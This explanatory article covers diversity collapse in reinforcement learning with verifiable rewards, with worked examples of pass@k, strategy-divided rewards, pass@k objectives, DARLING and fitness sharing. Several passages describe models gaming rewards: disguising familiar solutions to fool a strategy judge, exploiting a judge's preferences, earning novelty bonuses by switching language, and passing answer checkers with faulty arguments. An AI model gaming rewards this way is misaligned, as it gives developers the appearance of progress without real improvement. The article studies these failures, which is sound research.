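In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model makes several attempts at each mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answers. The attempts form a kind of team in which every member is the same model. The training algorithm makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. This usually raises the chance that the model's first attempt is right, but it can also reduce the number of ways the model can solve a problem.

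### Why first-try accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Researchers often measure this loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems and the model solves each on 30 percent of its attempts. Averaged over the test, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@10 is 0.97. If training raises the success rate to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 0.45 but pass@10 falls to 0.50.

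Pass@k is the coverage of k agents that all follow the same random rule. On any one problem it depends only on $p$, so it makes no difference whether the correct attempts use one strategy or five. Using several strategies helps on new problems, where the model can't predict which one will work. Suppose one strategy always solves 80 percent of new problems, and another always solves the remaining 20 percent. A model that uses only the first has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 0.80. If it uses the second in a tenth of its attempts, pass@1 falls to 0.74 but pass@10 rises to 0.93.

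Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain why ordinary training reduces the variety of a model's solutions. The training objective counts only the total probability of correct solutions, so a model that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that alternates between several. A solution that happens to appear in more of the sampled attempts gets more reinforcement, so it appears even more often in the next round. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, a model that began with equal probabilities still concentrated on one of them, whichever had got ahead by chance.

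A strategy that has become rare seldom recovers. If the model uses it on 1 percent of attempts, it appears in about 8 percent of batches of eight, and only those batches can reinforce it.

### Dividing the learning signal

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, make attempts that use the same strategy share their learning signal. For each problem:

1. The model makes several attempts.
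2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A judge, which is another language model, groups the attempts by strategy.
4. The algorithm turns the rewards into learning signals and divides each signal by a power of its group's size.

If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$ and belongs to a group of $n_i$ attempts, its signal is

$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{n_i^{\alpha}},$$

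where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards. A positive signal makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. With $\alpha=0$, this is a common training method called GRPO.

Suppose five of eight attempts are correct and use one strategy, one is correct and uses another, and two are wrong and share a third. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The table shows the signal for each attempt.

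| | Number of attempts | α = 0 (ordinary training) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common strategy, correct | 5 | 0.577 | 0.258 | 0.115 |
| Rare strategy, correct | 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Shared error | 2 | −1.732 | −1.225 | −0.866 |

With $\alpha=1$, the five common attempts get 0.577 in total, the same as the single rare one. Under ordinary training, they get five times as much as the rare one in total. The rule splits a reward among attempts that use the same strategy, rather than among agents that give the same answer. Every correct attempt still gets a positive signal, so the model has no reason to give an answer that the checker would reject.

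The formula also reduces the penalty for a common error. The two wrong attempts each get −0.866 because they share a strategy, but would each get −1.732 if they had failed in different ways. The formula therefore penalizes an unusual failure more than a common one, which discourages exploration. If seven of eight attempts failed in the same way, their combined penalty would fall from 2.65 to 0.38, even though this is the error the model most needs to unlearn. Dividing only the signals of correct attempts would avoid both effects.

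If all eight attempts are correct, every signal is zero before the division and stays zero after it, so the rule does nothing to balance the strategies. It also can't help a strategy that none of the eight attempts used. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) makes this second objection to the whole family of methods. Its method preserves varied correct solutions the model produced before training and selectively reuses them during training.

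### What the trained models gained

Hu and colleagues worked with three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and with problems in mathematics, physics and medical diagnosis. Their main measure is the area under the pass@k curve, which is roughly the average pass@k over every k up to some limit. On AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, Qwen2.5-7B had the following areas with a limit of 256 attempts:

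| | Area under the pass@k curve |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.302 |
| Ordinary training | 0.273 |
| Training with the divided signal | 0.335 |

Ordinary training had made the model worse on this measure. The new method beat ordinary training by 0.044 with a limit of 64 attempts, 0.058 with 128 and 0.062 with 256. The gains in physics and medicine were smaller.

Hu and colleagues also compared their method with DAPO and Forking Token, two others that aim to keep a model exploring. With Qwen3-8B and a limit of 64 attempts, their method's area on mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, was 0.217, compared with 0.201 for DAPO and 0.205 for Forking Token. In physics it was 0.365, compared with 0.361 for DAPO and 0.354 for Forking Token. The 0.004 lead over DAPO in physics could easily be due to chance.

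The researchers then collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, sorted them into distinct methods, and counted how many of these the model used in 32 attempts. The trained Qwen2.5 model used more methods than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it used all five human methods, while the original used two. But the comparison doesn't include a model with ordinary training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dividing the signal.

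It is also hard to say what counts as a different strategy. One problem asks for the number of ways to colour the edges of a two-by-two grid so that each square has two red and two blue sides. Hu and colleagues list four human methods, and credit the original model with one and the trained model with three. But all four reference solutions rely on the number of red edges inside the grid and reach the same subtotals of 1, 16, 48, 16 and 1, so the trained model may partly have found new ways to describe the same method.

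### When the judge makes mistakes

The judge is instructed to separate solutions only if their overall strategies are completely distinct, and to ignore differences in individual steps. A grouping mistake can change the signals a lot. If the judge puts one of the five common attempts in its own group, that attempt's signal rises from 0.115 to 0.577. If it puts the rare attempt in the common group, all six attempts get a signal of 0.096.

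Mistaking a familiar solution for a new one is the more dangerous error, because training reinforces whatever caused it. A model could learn to write a familiar solution so that it looks new to the judge, much as an auditor gains by presenting a duplicate as a separate flaw.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge model recognises different approaches. Two annotators compared the solutions in each of 80 pairs of correct solutions, and they agreed on 64 pairs (80 percent). The judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final human labels on 85 percent of all pairs. It was wrong on only two of the pairs on which the annotators agreed, but it matched the researchers' own decision on only six of the 16 disputed pairs.

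A judge like this is good enough to measure diversity in ordinary solutions. But when Lee and colleagues used its verdicts as a training reward, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of using more approaches. They consider how to train a model directly to use different approaches an open problem.

This result casts doubt on whether Hu and colleagues' models learned more strategies, but not on their higher pass@k in mathematics and physics. A model can cause the judge to misclassify its strategy without producing more answers that the checker accepts. The pass@k evidence is weaker in medicine, because a language model also decided whether each diagnosis was correct.

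Measures that don't use a judge have a different problem. Lee and colleagues examined DQO, which rewards solutions for having different embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning), and two versions of DIVER, which reward different wording or equations. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem.

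| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| Ordinary | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| Different embeddings | 31.9% | 66.2% | 1.51 |
| Different wording | 38.4% | 72.2% | 1.52 |
| Different equations | 39.4% | 71.1% | 1.57 |

All three methods led this model to use fewer approaches than ordinary training did. With a smaller model, two of the three led to slightly more approaches than ordinary training. Ordinary training raised pass@32 but reduced the number of approaches, so a higher pass@k does not prove that reasoning is more varied.

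The checker can also pass a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number, because it usually tests only the final answer. One of Hu and colleagues' physics training problems asks for a proof and lists the correct answer as "0", so any attempt that ends in 0 would pass. Such faulty arguments may well be unusual, in which case the formula would give them as much weight as a rare valid strategy.

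### Training on pass@k directly

Developers can avoid the judge by using pass@k itself as the training objective. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive a way to do this from $n$ attempts, of which $c$ are correct. They estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt.

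They mainly tested a marginal-contribution version of the reward, which gives a correct attempt credit only from groups in which all the other attempts are wrong. In the example with six correct attempts out of eight and $k=2$, each correct attempt gets 0.071 because two of its seven possible partners are wrong. If only one attempt were correct, it would get 0.25.

Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. But on a single problem, the five attempts that use the common strategy and the one that uses the rare strategy all get 0.071, because this value doesn't depend on strategy. The method can preserve a rare strategy only if that strategy solves problems on which the common one usually fails.

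Walder and Karkhanis found a trade-off when they trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems. Compared with ordinary training, training for pass@8 raised pass@16 from 42.6 to 48.4 percent but lowered pass@1 from 22.2 to 20.7 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, pass@16 rose by 5.1 points and pass@1 fell by 2.5. Changing k during training avoided much of this trade-off and often improved both measures.

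*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how pass@1 can fall. The gradient of pass@k weights each problem by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. In the paper's toy example, the model solves an easy problem 86 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time, and improving on one makes it worse on the other. With $k=10$, the hard problem has nearly 20 million times the weight of the easy one, so training raises the success rate on the hard problem and lowers it on the easy one.

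*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from pass@k training followed by ordinary training than from either alone. On a set of logic and number puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 12.9 percent at the first attempt after ordinary training, 17.9 percent after pass@k training, and 30.8 percent after both in that order.

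The same sequence raised the score of a model with 32 billion parameters from 45.2 to only 46.8 percent. Much of the difference between the two models' gains came from particular types of puzzle. On cryptography puzzles, the smaller model scored 1.2 percent after ordinary training and 96.9 percent after the sequence, while the larger model scored 95.8 percent after ordinary training alone. Pass@k training seems most useful when ordinary training has got stuck.

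*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that training can teach a model something new even when pass@k falls. A problem that the model solves on 2 percent of attempts already has a pass@256 of 99.4 percent, so more practice on it can hardly raise this measure but can damage performance on other problems. When training was limited to problems that the model had never been observed to solve, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above its level before training. Even ordinary training made some previously unsolvable problems solvable.

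Lochab and colleagues' own method also doesn't optimize pass@k directly. It penalizes the model for spreading probability unevenly over correct solutions, which shifts the training signal towards those it rarely gives. The method raised pass@64 on the 2024 AIME by up to 10 percentage points. Lochab and colleagues also report up to 45 percent more variety in the equations, but according to Lee and colleagues' findings, different equations are weak evidence of different approaches.

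### Multiplying quality by novelty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced DARLING, which applies the novelty bonus earlier. It multiplies each attempt's reward by the fraction of the other attempts that differ from it in meaning before subtracting the average.

In the example with eight attempts, each common correct attempt differs from three of the other seven, so its reward is 3/7. The rare one gets 1 and the wrong ones get 0. Subtracting the average of 0.393, without further rescaling, gives signals of 0.036 for each common correct attempt, 0.607 for the rare one and −0.393 for each wrong one. Applying the fractions before subtracting the average gives rare solutions an advantage even when all the attempts are correct. However, a correct attempt can get a negative signal. If six attempts used the common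 strategy, one used the rare one and one was wrong, each common attempt would get −0.054, and training would make a correct solution less likely.

This doesn't seem to have hurt accuracy in practice. On four mathematics contests, DARLING beat ordinary training on pass@1 by 3.5 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. On pass@128, it led by 7.6 points with the smaller model and 10.2 points with the larger one.

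The choice of novelty measure mattered more than the method of combining novelty with quality. Li and colleagues tried measuring novelty by counting four-word sequences that appeared in no other attempt, instead of using a model to compare meanings. The smaller model's pass@1 then fell to 22.5 percent, below the 23.4 percent from ordinary training and the 26.9 percent from DARLING. The model had often earned the novelty bonus by switching to another language or remarking on how difficult the problem was.

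### Fitness sharing in genetic algorithms

Making similar solutions share a reward is an old idea in computer science. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies and combines the better ones, and discards the worse ones. The population therefore tends to converge on a single solution. In 1987, David Goldberg and Jon Richardson proposed fitness sharing to prevent this. In the form given by *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2015), a candidate with fitness $f_i$ receives

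$$f_i' = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j \mathrm{sh}(d_{ij})},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is its distance from candidate $j$, and the function $\mathrm{sh}$ falls from 1 for identical candidates to 0 for very different ones. Suppose a candidate has a fitness of 10, one exact copy, and one neighbour for which $\mathrm{sh}$ is 0.5. Counting itself, it divides 10 by 2.5 and receives 4. *Genetic Algorithms for multimodal optimization* (2015) compares this to limited resources in each region.

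If $\mathrm{sh}$ is 1 within a group and 0 outside it, the sum is the size of the group. Hu and colleagues' rule with $\alpha=1$ divides by the same number, but uses a judge in place of the distance function. Both methods require someone to decide in advance which differences count.

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes M2N2, a method that evolves a population of neural networks by merging pairs of them. Each training question is worth a fixed amount, which the models that answer it share in proportion to their scores. Suppose each question is worth 1. If two models both solve questions 1 and 2, and a third solves only question 3, all three have a fitness of 1. The third model survives because it solves a question the others can't, and nobody has to measure how different it is from them.

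Abrantes and colleagues can also strengthen the competition by raising the number of successful models to a power $\alpha$ before dividing. With $\alpha=2$, the first two models would have a fitness of 0.5 each and the third would still have 1. Without competition, the first two would have 2 each.

The researchers evolved populations of 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Throughout the run with M2N2, nearly every training image was classified correctly by at least one network, while an ordinary genetic algorithm lost this coverage early. The researchers then merged a language model good at mathematics with one good at online shopping tasks. M2N2's best merged model averaged 63.5 percent on the two tests, against 60.1 percent for the ordinary genetic algorithm. It kept nearly all of the shopping skill but scored 40 percent in mathematics, against 74 percent for the original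 mathematics model.

M2N2 depends on having many questions. If a developer applied its rule to several attempts at one mathematics problem, all the correct attempts would share one reward, whatever their strategy. The rule would favour hard problems over easy ones, as pass@k training does, but it would not help preserve a rare strategy when a common one solves the same problem.

### When nobody can check the answer

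Without a checker, a reward for novelty would also reward unusual mistakes. Suppose each of the eight attempts received 1 divided by the size of its group. The five common correct attempts would get 0.2 each and the rare correct one would get 1. But a wrong attempt would also get 1 if no other attempt had made the same mistake. Most problems have far more wrong answers than correct strategies, so the easiest way for a model to get the full reward would be to make a different mistake each time.

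Chen and colleagues tested whether rewarding wrong attempts explained the benefits of pass@k training. They gave 10, 30 or 50 percent of wrong attempts the reward for a correct one. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, and they declined more as the share of rewarded errors grew.

Diversity can also increase without improving coverage. Abrantes and colleagues compared M2N2 with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that reserves places in the population for different kinds of candidate. In the digit experiment, MAP-Elites reserved places according to accuracy on odd and even digits, so some places always went to networks that were bad at both. Its population became steadily more diverse but never covered as many images as M2N2's.

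For open-ended requests, a developer can replace the checker with a model that scores quality. Li and colleagues did this with 10,000 requests from real users. They measured variety by counting answers with distinct meanings to the same request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average count was 5.3 before training, 2.1 after training on quality alone and 5.5 after training with DARLING. The model's win rate on a standard test of answer quality rose from 32 percent to 49 percent with training on quality alone, and to 55 percent with DARLING. These win rates measure improvement as judged by another language model, GPT-4o.

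In Li and colleagues' test, adding the quality and novelty scores worked almost as well as multiplying them, with a win rate of 53 percent and an average of 5.2 distinct answers. Multiplying should protect quality, because a worthless answer gets nothing however unusual it is, while novelty could make up for poor quality if the scores were added.

The reward can still lead a model away from its best guess. Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B four times for a single website to check first for a leather wallet. It named Amazon every time before DARLING training, and Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again afterwards. Four people who asked this question would together see more shops, but none would see the model's original choice.
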